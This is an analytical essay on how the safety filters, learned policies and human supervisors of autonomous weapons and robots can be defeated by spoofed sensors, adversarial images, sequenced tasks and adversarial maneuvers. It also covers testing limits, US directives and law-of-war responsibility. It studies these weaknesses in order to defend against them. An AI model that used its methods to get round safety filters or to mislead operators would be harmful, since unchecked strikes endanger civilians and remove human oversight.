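The attacks in these flights were easier to defend against than a real attack would be. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but the researchers fed the filter two copies of one controller's output and altered one copy in software. The copies were identical until the attack began, whereas the outputs of independent sensors never agree perfectly.

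The filter also received eight measurements, two of position and two of velocity along each of two axes, and could tolerate only one false measurement. A spoofed satellite signal that moves the calculated position north-east changes two position measurements in one receiver, or four if both receivers pick it up. With more than one false measurement, the true state may be missing from the list, and the guarantee no longer applies. A second satellite receiver therefore adds little protection against an enemy that can spoof both at once. A camera that compares the ground with stored images, like the one on Russia's Geran drones, would add more.

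The filter may find no safe action even when the number of false readings is within the permitted limit. If one reading puts the drone beyond the north fence and another puts it beyond the south fence, the drone would have to fly south and north at once. Tan and colleagues' drone then receives a command to stop moving, which works only for aircraft that can hover.

Checking every set of sensors also becomes slow as the number of sets grows. Eight sensors with one possible compromise give eight sets to check, while 20 sensors with five possible compromises give 15,504. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that calculates a safe action without listing the possible states, though it can restrict the system more than necessary.

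### False images

Rober and colleagues designed GUARDIAN for systems that get their position from a single camera and a neural network, and so can't compare sensors. It assumes that an attacker can change each number in the network's input by no more than a fixed amount. Software calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's estimate across all images within that range, and GUARDIAN widens the bounds by the network's ordinary error. It then applies a worst-case filter to every state between the bounds instead of to a single estimate.

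In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway 20 metres wide, altered images steered the unprotected aircraft off the edge. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did 100,000 other simulated paths consistent with the images. At one point the filter's bounds on the aircraft's position included positions off the runway, but it still found a safe response because a full right turn helped from every possible position. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, a third of the time available.

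Rober and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that located itself by its distance from four landmarks. An ordinary worst-case filter let the vehicle leave the permitted area in some runs. GUARDIAN kept it inside in every run, and acted more cautiously where the landmarks gave poor information.

The guarantee holds only if the distortion stays within the assumed maximum. FlyTrap's patterned umbrella replaced part of the picture completely, a far larger change than the slight alterations in these tests. Designers could raise the maximum to cover it, but the bounds might then become so wide that almost no action would pass. GUARDIAN also needs a steering direction that is safe from every possible state near the edge, and it can confirm part of this condition only while the system is running. All the results come from simulations, and the runway images had just 128 pixels.

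Filters that make no allowance for bad data can rank differently depending on what is wrong with the data. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026) ran separate tests in which the distances sent to a simulated humanoid robot's filters were noisy or delayed. With one filter, the robot collided far more often when the distances were noisy but had the fewest collisions when they were delayed. Another filter handled noise well but had the most collisions at the longest delay. The results are preliminary and cover one task, but they suggest that a buyer who tested only for noise could choose the filter that handles delay worst.

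### Unexpected motion

A filter also predicts how its own vehicle will move, and this prediction can be wrong even without an attacker. In *SAFE-GIL* (2024), a small drone with a safety filter hit an obstacle in two of five flights through one layout. The drone avoided the obstacle in a simulation that used a simplified model of it and no control delay, so the filter failed because the real drone moved differently from the modelled one.

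Predictions about other vehicles are easier for an enemy to upset. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that walked between waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. The robot's safety filters were designed for a drone that keeps a constant heading and speed, but this drone turned toward the robot at random moments. In one comparison, when the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it using a standard filter but avoided it using the new one. Random turns are a weaker test than an opponent looking for the filter's mistakes.

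*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that test. Its four-legged robots played a game on a 5.2-metre-long field, each trying to reach the other's end. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost immediately. The researchers first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot break these rules. They then trained the playing policy with the filter correcting its actions, and kept the same filter for the matches.

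In simulation, this combination won more often than eight other methods for training safe policies, including ones that use penalties and cost thresholds. It also had the lowest exploitability against the strongest opponent the researchers tried. A real robot trained this way then played a person whose tactics it hadn't met in training. It scored by feinting past the person and defended its own end, while robots trained with other methods fell, left the field or ran into the person.

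This is encouraging for the guard drone, but Wu and colleagues' filter is itself a learned neural network, and nobody has proved that it always works. They proved that a perfect filter needn't make a policy exploitable if the opponent also keeps to safe moves, but an enemy willing to crash its own drone doesn't meet that condition. A human player is also a less thorough test than a newly trained adversary, which is what exposed KataGo's weaknesses.

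### No safe movement left

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, defeated filters without falsifying any data. They gave a humanoid robot ordinary tasks, such as moving its hand to a certain point, through the interface available to any user. The robot could complete its original task safely, and it could also complete an extra task that the attacker requested. But if it did the extra task first, the original task ended in a collision or left the robot stuck. They found such cases for all seven filters they tested.

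Each filter calculates a danger score that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. When the filter intervenes, it requires the score to fall at a rate that depends on its settings. This can go wrong in two ways.

The response can be too weak. Slowing down lowers the score even while the robot is still getting closer, so the robot can meet the filter's requirement at every moment and still hit the obstacle. The required response can also be beyond the robot's power. A movement that meets the requirement exists only if

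C ≥ D + L,

where C is the fastest reduction in the score that the robot's motors can produce, D is the reduction the filter requires, and L is how fast the score would rise if the motors did nothing.

Suppose a robot arm is 10 centimetres from a shelf and moving toward it at 1 metre a second. If the filter requires it to brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.125 metres to stop, so it hits the shelf. It must brake at 5 or more to stop in time. If the motors can manage only 5.5, the filter's calculation has no solution when the required braking is 6. The required braking must therefore be between 5 and 5.5, and that range changes with the arm's speed and posture.

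Bao and colleagues found the same pattern when they adjusted one of the filters. Requiring a stronger response prevented the collision up to a point, but then the task failed again because the robot couldn't produce the response. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had changed from the wrist to the elbow, where the robot had less control over the distance. Four of the seven filters relax their requirement when the robot can't meet it, so they always produce an action, but the action may not prevent the collision.

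The researchers then tried one randomly chosen case for each filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. The failures also occurred on the real robot, and in the case they describe in detail, its arm struck the obstacle.

These results show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. In the first simulations, the researchers chose the obstacle's position as well as the extra task. They later used scenes from a standard benchmark, but kept only those they had already found to be vulnerable. In those scenes, extra tasks picked at random caused a failure 35% of the time, and an automated search raised this to 66%. According to the abstract, the search produced three times as many successful attacks as random choice, but the results show 1.86 times as many (3,277 against 1,760).

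The attackers also knew the filter's settings, the room's layout and the robot's next task. An enemy would rarely know all this about a weapon and couldn't submit tasks to it. The enemy could move to influence where the weapon goes, since the policy responds to what it observes, but nobody has shown that this would cause the same failures.

The filters failed largely because they plan only the next movement, unlike the F-16's wrapper, which checks that a recovery is still possible. Bao and colleagues see prediction as the remedy, but they consider it an open research problem to build a filter that can guarantee a safe movement at every future step.

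### Can a weapon simply hold fire?

For the decision to release a munition, the easiest of the four assumptions to meet is usually that a safe action exists, because a weapon can often respect its limits by not firing. A collision filter has to find a movement that avoids the obstacle, but holding fire needs no stopping distance or motor power. It also satisfies limits on area, time, target class and number of shots all at once. The rule against early passing worked in KataGo for a similar reason, because the program always had another legal move.

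Holding fire also helps when position readings conflict. The weapon may have no safe direction to fly, but it can refuse to fire unless every possible position satisfies the area limit. One accurate reading is then enough to prevent a strike outside the area. But an enemy who falsifies one reading can stop the weapon from firing at all.

That drawback matters most when holding fire is dangerous. The Patriot battery at Dhahran broke no engagement limit when it held fire, yet 28 soldiers died. If a warship's gun fires only when two sensors both detect a missile, an enemy can get a missile through by blinding one of them. If either sensor's detection is enough, a single false detection could make the gun shoot at a friendly aircraft. A wrapper can apply either rule, but the commander has to decide which mistake is worse.

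Holding fire also doesn't deal with the weapon's movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem in factories. Cutting the power makes a conventional robot arm safe but makes a walking robot fall over, because a walking robot needs working controls even to stand still. An armed drone that holds fire must likewise keep flying and then land somewhere.

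A loitering munition has even less freedom, because it attacks by flying into its target. To hold fire it must turn away, so a safe movement must again be found. If it dives at 60 metres a second and needs two seconds to turn away, it can't abort in the last 120 metres.

A safety wrapper can hold fire only before a munition is released. An unguided bomb dropped from 2,000 metres takes about 20 seconds to reach the ground, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in that time. To ensure that no such car could enter the blast area before impact, the wrapper would have to forbid release whenever a civilian car was within 280 metres of that area. This would prevent most strikes in a town, so commanders would probably accept a less cautious prediction of where cars will go and some risk that it is wrong. An operator can steer some guided munitions away after launch,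 but only while the link works and there is still somewhere harmless to send them.

The ability to hold fire helps least when the wrapper wrongly classifies a target as permitted, because it prevents an unintended engagement only if something reveals the mistake in time. The soldiers who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have held fire, but their display showed the aircraft as an incoming missile. A wrapper with the same information would have approved the shot.

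The secure safety filter shows how a second source of information can expose a false position. The laws of motion connect a vehicle's position, speed and commands, so software can test whether the readings are consistent. No comparable law connects a vehicle's appearance to whether it is a missile launcher or a plywood copy, or to who is inside. A camera and a radar can both be wrong if the decoy imitates the shape and radar reflection of a real launcher. None of the filters tested here checks what a target is, so their results give no reason to expect a wrapper to withstand a good decoy.

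## Would testing or a human supervisor catch the weakness?

Armed forces can test the weapon before it enters service and have a person watch it in use, and either might catch a failure that a safety wrapper would let through. Both work best against faults that turn up by chance, but an enemy looks for faults on purpose and may find some that testers never met and operators wouldn't notice.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

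Suppose testers fly the guard drone against 3,000 intruders, each on a path drawn at random, and it never crosses the fence. If its true rate of crossing were p, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

For p = 0.1% this comes to about 5%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials, which is feasible in a simulator but not with live flights.

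The result holds only for intruders drawn the same way as the test intruders. Suppose one maneuver always lures the drone over the fence, and one in 100,000 random paths contains it. The average failure rate is then 0.001%, far lower than the testers claimed, and 3,000 trials have only a 3% chance of including the maneuver. But an enemy that knows the maneuver can make the drone fail every time.

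The runner in You Shall Not Pass had a gap of this kind. Testers who tried it only against randomly moving opponents would have approved it, and it would then have lost most of its games to the adversary.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for situations that make the policy fail, rather than sampling situations at random. In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested this approach on simulated driving and humanoid policies. Versions from early in training fail often, so the researchers used those failures to predict which starting conditions would make the finished policy fail, and tried these first. They found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing did. The method works only if the finished policy fails in situations like those in which the earlier versions failed. It also varies only the starting conditions, so it doesn't test the policy against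 an enemy who reacts to what the policy does.

A trained adversary does react, and it gives testers an example of the failure that they can replay, study and use for retraining, as KataGo's developer did. To test an engagement limit, testers have to reward the adversary for breaches, not just wins. They also have to test the policy together with its sensors and wrapper, because the wrapper may block an error by the policy or fail in its own way.

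A test in which no trained adversary succeeds proves little, because a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on what the best opponent could do. After KataGo's nine rounds of retraining, testers who replayed only the old attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved, but a new adversary still beat it. Playing 3,000 games against one adversary without a failure limits the estimated failure rate only for that adversary.

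A search that finds no weakness is more informative if the same search method finds a known flaw in an older version of the policy. Testers should also state how much access and computing power the search used, since an enemy may have more of either.

### Two DARPA programmes

DARPA has funded work on both defences and attacks. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) began in 2019 and dealt mainly with software that recognises things such as objects in pictures. Its public results are largely tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to confuse object detectors. Researchers took the photographs in public places, so the angle, distance and light vary as they would outdoors.

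These tools can help testers examine the part of a weapon that labels targets, but they are less helpful for testing a policy that observes an opponent accurately and responds badly.

A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's description covers autonomous ground and air vehicles expected to enter service soon, and lists physical patterns, poisoned training data and stolen models among the threats. Operational exercises of this kind could test attacks in field conditions, which RAND says academic work seldom does. SABER doesn't appear to have published results, so outsiders can't say how often its team has made a system fail, or whether any system broke an engagement limit as a result.

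### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of Directive 3000.09, requires testing that takes an enemy into account. The table lists its main testing rules and the questions they leave to the testers.

| Subject | Rule | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy action | The weapon must work as expected against adaptive adversaries using "realistic and practicable countermeasures" | How hard must the testers' adversary search? |
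| Time and area | It must finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | What if a false position hides the breach? |
| Deception | Designers must make its AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing | How large an attack must it withstand? |
| Later changes | Testers must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features | How much testing must follow each retraining? |
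| Repairs | Testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly | How quickly is enough? |

An opponent that repeats a fixed list of tricks isn't "adaptive," so a test team that took the rule seriously would need people or software that change tactics after watching the weapon. But the directive doesn't mention trained adversaries, and "practicable" lets testers exclude an odd maneuver because no sensible pilot would fly it. The blocker on the ground and the Go adversary that lost to amateurs would both have looked like poor test opponents.

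The directive also gives no acceptable failure rate. It requires the department's research chief to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims, and says this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for a weapon, but it allows a programme to pass with a known weakness if officials consider the risk acceptable.

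The rules on repair and retesting are in tension. A drone's owner would want to retrain it after each new attack, but every retrained policy may have new flaws, so earlier clean trials are only weak evidence about the new policy. The directive calls for automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, which would make repeated tests affordable.

Some weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. A new version needs fresh approval if its algorithms or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from what the officials approved. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden, large-scale attacks are exempt from the review if they target objects and not people, but the testing rules still apply to them.

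Outsiders can do little to check how well this works. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and which weapons it has reviewed. NATO's principles for military AI also call for testing safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, but they are less specific than the directive about the enemy.

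### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. No updated version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the department has finished one or what it changes.

The memorandum could lead to either looser or stricter testing rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. Testers who applied that definition strictly would have to look beyond the situations they expect, which is where adversarial policies succeed. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods within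 120 days, but allows officials to withhold some of them from publication.

A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary how the department would balance speed against foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". His letter gives a motive that testers would overlook if they looked only for lost battles. An enemy might provoke such an incident so that the country hosting American forces restricts their bases or flights. One strike on the wrong house could be more useful for this than many drones missing their targets.

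Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, along with testing criteria. It would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be valuable because an enemy that is still practising may cause several near misses before it succeeds. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check weapons against adaptive adversaries, but the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress still hadn't settled the matter in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include safeguards in the bill.

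Written rules also work only if people follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive's testing rules, so the finding doesn't show that any weapon skipped a required test.

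### The bus that looked like an ostrich

In 2013 researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person would see no difference, and a recognition network labelled it an ostrich. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Daniele Amoroso, Denise Garcia and Guglielmo Tamburrini base their case for human control on such errors. An enemy could exploit them to turn a weapon on something protected. An operator who can inspect the target and stop the attack would catch the mistake, because a person would still read the manipulated image correctly. Human control is therefore useful as a fail-safe, apart from any moral reasons for it.

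The argument is strong for errors of this kind. One network labelled a turtle a rifle, but anyone shown a clear photograph of it would see a turtle. People make plenty of mistakes too, but a supervisor can catch the machine's errors without being more accurate overall, as long as the two seldom make the same mistake. A second sensor of a different kind helps for the same reason.

Relying on a human supervisor assumes that the operator sees the picture and not just the label, has time to look at it, and is willing to overrule the machine. The soldiers who ran Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 largely lacked all three.

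### Two Patriot shootdowns

The crew that shot down the British Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at them. According to the British accident summary, they had about one minute to decide. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have exposed the error. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

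On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The commander ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched once they were ready. The people supervising the weapon had misunderstood what their order would do.

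No enemy deceived either battery, and the Patriot sorted its targets by rules that people had written. But the cases suggest that a human supervisor gives little protection when the machine's error appears on the screen as an ordinary alert.

They also show the limits of random testing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. This gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill someone. If it misjudged one aircraft in a million, 3,000 random trials would have had a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault.

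### How readily people defer

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues used a simple flight simulator to measure how much people over-trust a computer aid. Students watched a set of gauges, and some also had an aid that announced when they needed to act. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes wasn't. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

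In a more recent experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then showed one picture again without its mark and asked whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their choice. Most of those it disagreed with reversed their choice, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

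Neither experiment tested trained soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues also made the task hard on purpose, and people unsure of their memory have some reason to listen to an adviser. Skitka and colleagues' result is more worrying for human supervision of a weapon, because those students had reliable evidence on the same display and still missed the error. Training with deliberate false alarms might help, but an operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels will have good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

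### How much time the operator gets

Suppose a loitering munition dives at 60 metres a second and needs two seconds to turn away. If the operator takes five seconds to compare the picture with the label, and the radio link adds one, the operator must start looking when the munition is at least 480 metres from the target. If the camera can't show that a launcher is plywood until 300 metres, the operator will recognise the decoy too late to stop the attack. Workload also matters, because an operator who must approve targets for 20 drones, each proposing one a minute, has three seconds for each target.

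The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no formal definition. It also describes weapons that could complete an attack alone but reportedly wait for an operator's consent because their users choose to run them that way. A commander could drop that safeguard under pressure without changing the weapon.

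Approval can also go out of date. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The current definitions leave unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks in the area. An enemy that expected such an attack could use those 20 minutes to move its tanks away and leave something else there.

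Some of the most important decisions may happen before any weapon takes off. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that can pick targets and assign them to many drones without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon, mainly because it makes the lethal decision. Classifying it that way would also affect testing, because one false target in the software could reach several drones at once, and every operator further down the chain would see the same wrong label.

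### What would look normal on the screen

The table rates a supervisor's chance of catching each type of error. The ratings are inferences from the experiments and cases, because nobody has tested operators against all these forms of deception.

| Induced failure | What the operator would see | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels a harmless object a weapon | A picture that contradicts the label | Good, given a clear picture and enough time |
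| An odd maneuver confuses the policy | The drone circling or lurching about | Good, if the operator is watching its movement |
| An odd maneuver lures the drone over a boundary | A normal chase, then a map that shows the crossing | Fair, if the map is right and the link is fast |
| A convincing dummy stands beside a house | A picture that agrees with the label | Poor for the dummy, better for the house |
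| A false signal shifts the drone's position | A map that shows the drone inside its area | Poor, unless the video shows a landmark in the wrong place |
| The software takes a friendly aircraft for a missile | A missile symbol | Poor, unless another source identifies the aircraft |

Erratic movement is the easiest sign to spot, but an attack can break a limit without causing any. A policy can also perform its task well while breaking a limit, as Liu and colleagues' attacked robots did. High confidence doesn't show that a program is safe either, since KataGo's usually stayed high until just before it lost its ring of stones.

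The directive requires displays to give operators clear feedback on the system's status, but a drone could meet that requirement while reporting a false position. To catch the error, the operator needs information that doesn't depend on that position, such as raw video to compare with a map or a radar track from another unit. The crew that shot down the Tornado was missing communications equipment that might have provided such information, but jamming can block it even when the equipment is in place.

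## Who has broken the law if a deceived weapon strikes civilians?

If neither testing nor an operator catches a deception and the weapon kills civilians, each side will probably blame the other, and both could be right. Under the law of war, one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians, so whether the deceiver broke the law is a separate question from whether the weapon's user did. Both may also have acted lawfully, because an honest mistake isn't always a violation and a strike outside the weapon's engagement limits isn't necessarily illegal.

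### The rules for both sides

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. Four of them matter most here:

- Under the rule of distinction, a party may direct attacks only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.
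- Under the rule of proportionality, a party may not launch an attack if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
- An attacker must take precautions. It must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.
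- Every party, whether attacking or not, must take constant care to spare civilians. It must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

The treaty permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule or exploiting its trust in legal protection. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. A soldier commits perfidy by pretending to be wounded and then shooting the enemy medic who comes to help.

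### A dummy tank in an empty field

A dummy tank is a ruse. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), William Biggerstaff, who teaches the law of war at the US Naval War College, examined Ukraine's wooden copies of rocket launchers. He concluded that they are plainly lawful because they do not imitate anything protected from attack. A real launcher is a legitimate target, so a copy draws enemy fire. A force that uses a dummy tank has met its duty of care if it has good reason to think that nobody is near it.

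The side that fires at the dummy probably hasn't broken the law either. It must do everything feasible to verify its target, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, concludes that a simple error of judgment doesn't breach that duty. Failing to use available means of checking could breach it. In the centre's example, a state has the surveillance equipment to identify a target precisely but relies on flawed intelligence instead and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood.

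### The same dummy beside a hospital

If the dummy stands beside a hospital, any missile it attracts will endanger patients. An army that parked a real tank there for cover could breach the ban on using civilians as shields. That ban may not apply to the dummy, because its owner wants it to be fired at, not protected. But the owner must still take constant care to spare civilians, and would struggle to justify choosing the hospital when an empty field was available.

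The side using the weapon must weigh the harm it expects to the hospital against the advantage of destroying what it reasonably believes is a tank. If the weapon finds its own targets, someone must do this before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026. The user doesn't know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, so they must make sure that every strike it might make in the area and period in which it is active would be lawful.

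A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in a town therefore has to consider what the drone will do if it finds a tank beside a hospital. One feasible precaution is to forbid strikes near the hospital. If the munition can injure people 100 metres away and the drone's calculated position can be wrong by 50 metres, the no-strike zone must extend at least 150 metres from the building. A false position signal could defeat this precaution, so the commander also has to consider whether the enemy is known to spoof satellite navigation in the area.

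### When is a deception an attack?

The proportionality rule binds only attackers. If setting out the dummy counts as an attack, its owner also had to weigh the likely harm to patients against its own military gain. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if the people launching it can reasonably expect it to cause death, injury or damage, even though computer code isn't itself violent. The same reasoning could apply to a plywood tank or a printed sticker.

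In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies this reasoning to countermeasures that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. Kwik sorts them by what the deceiver wants and what it can foresee.

| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Strike its own side | The weapon takes its owner's tanks for enemy tanks | Yes |
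| Strike civilians | Bags with a printed pattern make shoppers register as fighters | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything else | The weapon detects tanks where there are none | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |
| Make any kind of error | Interference lowers the weapon's accuracy | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |
| Overlook its targets | A pattern on uniforms hides soldiers | Usually not |

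Some lawyers would dispute the last answer, because they would count any serious disruption of an enemy's military operations as an attack. The dispute matters little for civilians, since a weapon that overlooks soldiers rarely endangers anyone else.

If the deception is an attack, the deceiver takes on an attacker's duties. It must check that whatever the weapon will hit is a lawful target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and reduce that harm where it can, for instance by using the deception only when few civilians are nearby. If the deception isn't an attack, the deceiver doesn't have to weigh harm against gain, but it must still take constant care to spare civilians and may not trigger a strike that would obviously be a massacre.

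Under Kwik's test, a deceiver that makes a weapon detect nonexistent tanks near a hospital is attacking, even if the aim is only to protect real tanks. The test applies less clearly to a plywood dummy, because it exploits no weakness peculiar to AI and could fool a person too, although the harm is just as foreseeable.

Foreseeability also depends on time and place. In one of Kwik's examples, someone secretly makes a weapon more aggressive a month before its owner might use it. That person can't calculate the harm from an operation nobody has planned, so Kwik doubts that the interference is an attack, though it may still breach the duty of care.

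Kwik discusses AI that misidentifies things, not policies that respond badly to an opponent's movements. If the same test applied to maneuvers, an intruder that flew erratically and happened to draw a drone over a village would probably not be attacking the villagers. An intruder that had practised against a copy of the drone's policy might be attacking them, because the practice that makes such a maneuver work also makes the result foreseeable.

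### Where other lawyers draw the line

Kwik deliberately goes further than a 2020 manual by a group of legal experts. Under the manual, a hacker who chooses a weapon's target, or who intends the weapon to strike indiscriminately, is responsible for what follows. A hacker who could have foreseen indiscriminate strikes without intending them may have breached the duty of care, but the weapon's owner is still the attacker. Kwik objects that people often can't see the patterns that fool AI, so even a careful owner may be unable to protect civilians. If the deceiver doesn't have an attacker's duties, nobody will be weighing the danger to civilians.

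William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is more reluctant to shift responsibility. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he accepts that there is a good case for calling a state the attacker if it takes full control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. If the state deflects the missile without choosing a new target, he thinks the deflection is hard to describe as violent, and the state that fired the missile remains the attacker. Boothby calls these thoughts preliminary and expects many difficult cases between the two.

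The dummy beside the hospital is one of them. Whoever places it chooses where the missile will land, much as someone who redirects the missile would, although they never touch the missile, which suggests mere deflection. Kwik's answer therefore seems better here, while Boothby's suits a jammer that sends a missile off in an unknown direction.

The CCDCOE's analysis depends on whose civilians are in danger. In its scenario, a state hacks into an incoming missile and redirects it. Sending the missile back into an enemy neighbourhood is an unlawful attack. In *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), Tsvetelina van Benthem likewise argues that turning a missile back on the enemy is an attack. But the CCDCOE concludes that steering it into a neighbourhood the state itself controls isn't an attack, because the violence isn't directed "against the adversary". On this view, an army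 that puts a dummy beside a hospital in its own territory isn't attacking the patients, though it may breach its duty of care and, under human rights law, their right to life.

That reading follows the treaty's wording closely, but it means that an army owes less under the law of war when it endangers its own people. Human rights law can fill much of the gap. In one of the centre's cases, a commander steers a missile into a neighbourhood on his own side so that his state can accuse the enemy of a war crime. The centre finds that this clearly violates the right to life.

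A weapon can also come down in a country that isn't at war. Ukraine blames Russian electronic warfare for the loss of the drones that hit a fuel depot in Latvia. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states may then apply as well. Boothby asks whether the state that fired the weapon, the state that deflected it, or both would breach the ban, and whether it matters if either knew where the weapon would go. He leaves these questions open.

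### A marking that turns an ambulance into a target

Suppose someone sticks a pattern on an ambulance so that an enemy drone mistakes it for a missile launcher. If the purpose is to have the drone destroy the ambulance, then under Kwik's analysis this is a direct attack on civilians and possibly a war crime, even though the other side's drone fires the missile. Kwik suggests that an army might do this because a few such incidents could turn the local population against the drone's owner, or force the owner to withdraw a whole fleet that otherwise works well. If the ambulance and its crew were under the deceiver's own control, this would be a violation of the right to life instead of an attack under the Estonian centre's reading.

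The drone's owner has a better excuse than in the hospital case, because the pattern may be new and may mean nothing to a human observer. But a person looking at a clear picture would still see an ambulance, so the owner has to explain why nobody looked. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a user from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a drone with a human operator could have done the same job, with time for the operator to check, the rules may have required the owner to use it.

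### Can anyone deceive a machine perfidiously?

The reverse trick is to make the weapon classify soldiers as medics or civilians so that it spares them. If they then use that protection to kill an enemy, the act resembles perfidy, but perfidy requires betraying an adversary's trust. Kwik prefers the reading that only a human can be the adversary, since a machine just runs its program and has no trust to betray. He finds perfidy easier to establish if the false label leads a human operator to call off a strike, because the deceiver has then fooled a person.

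A good argument against this reading is that the ban exists so that fighters can respect signs of protection without endangering themselves. If soldiers regularly passed as medics to enemy drones, the drones' owners would have a reason to make the drones ignore the medic label, which would put real medics in more danger. Kwik recognises the danger to legal protection and offers his view only as a first thought.

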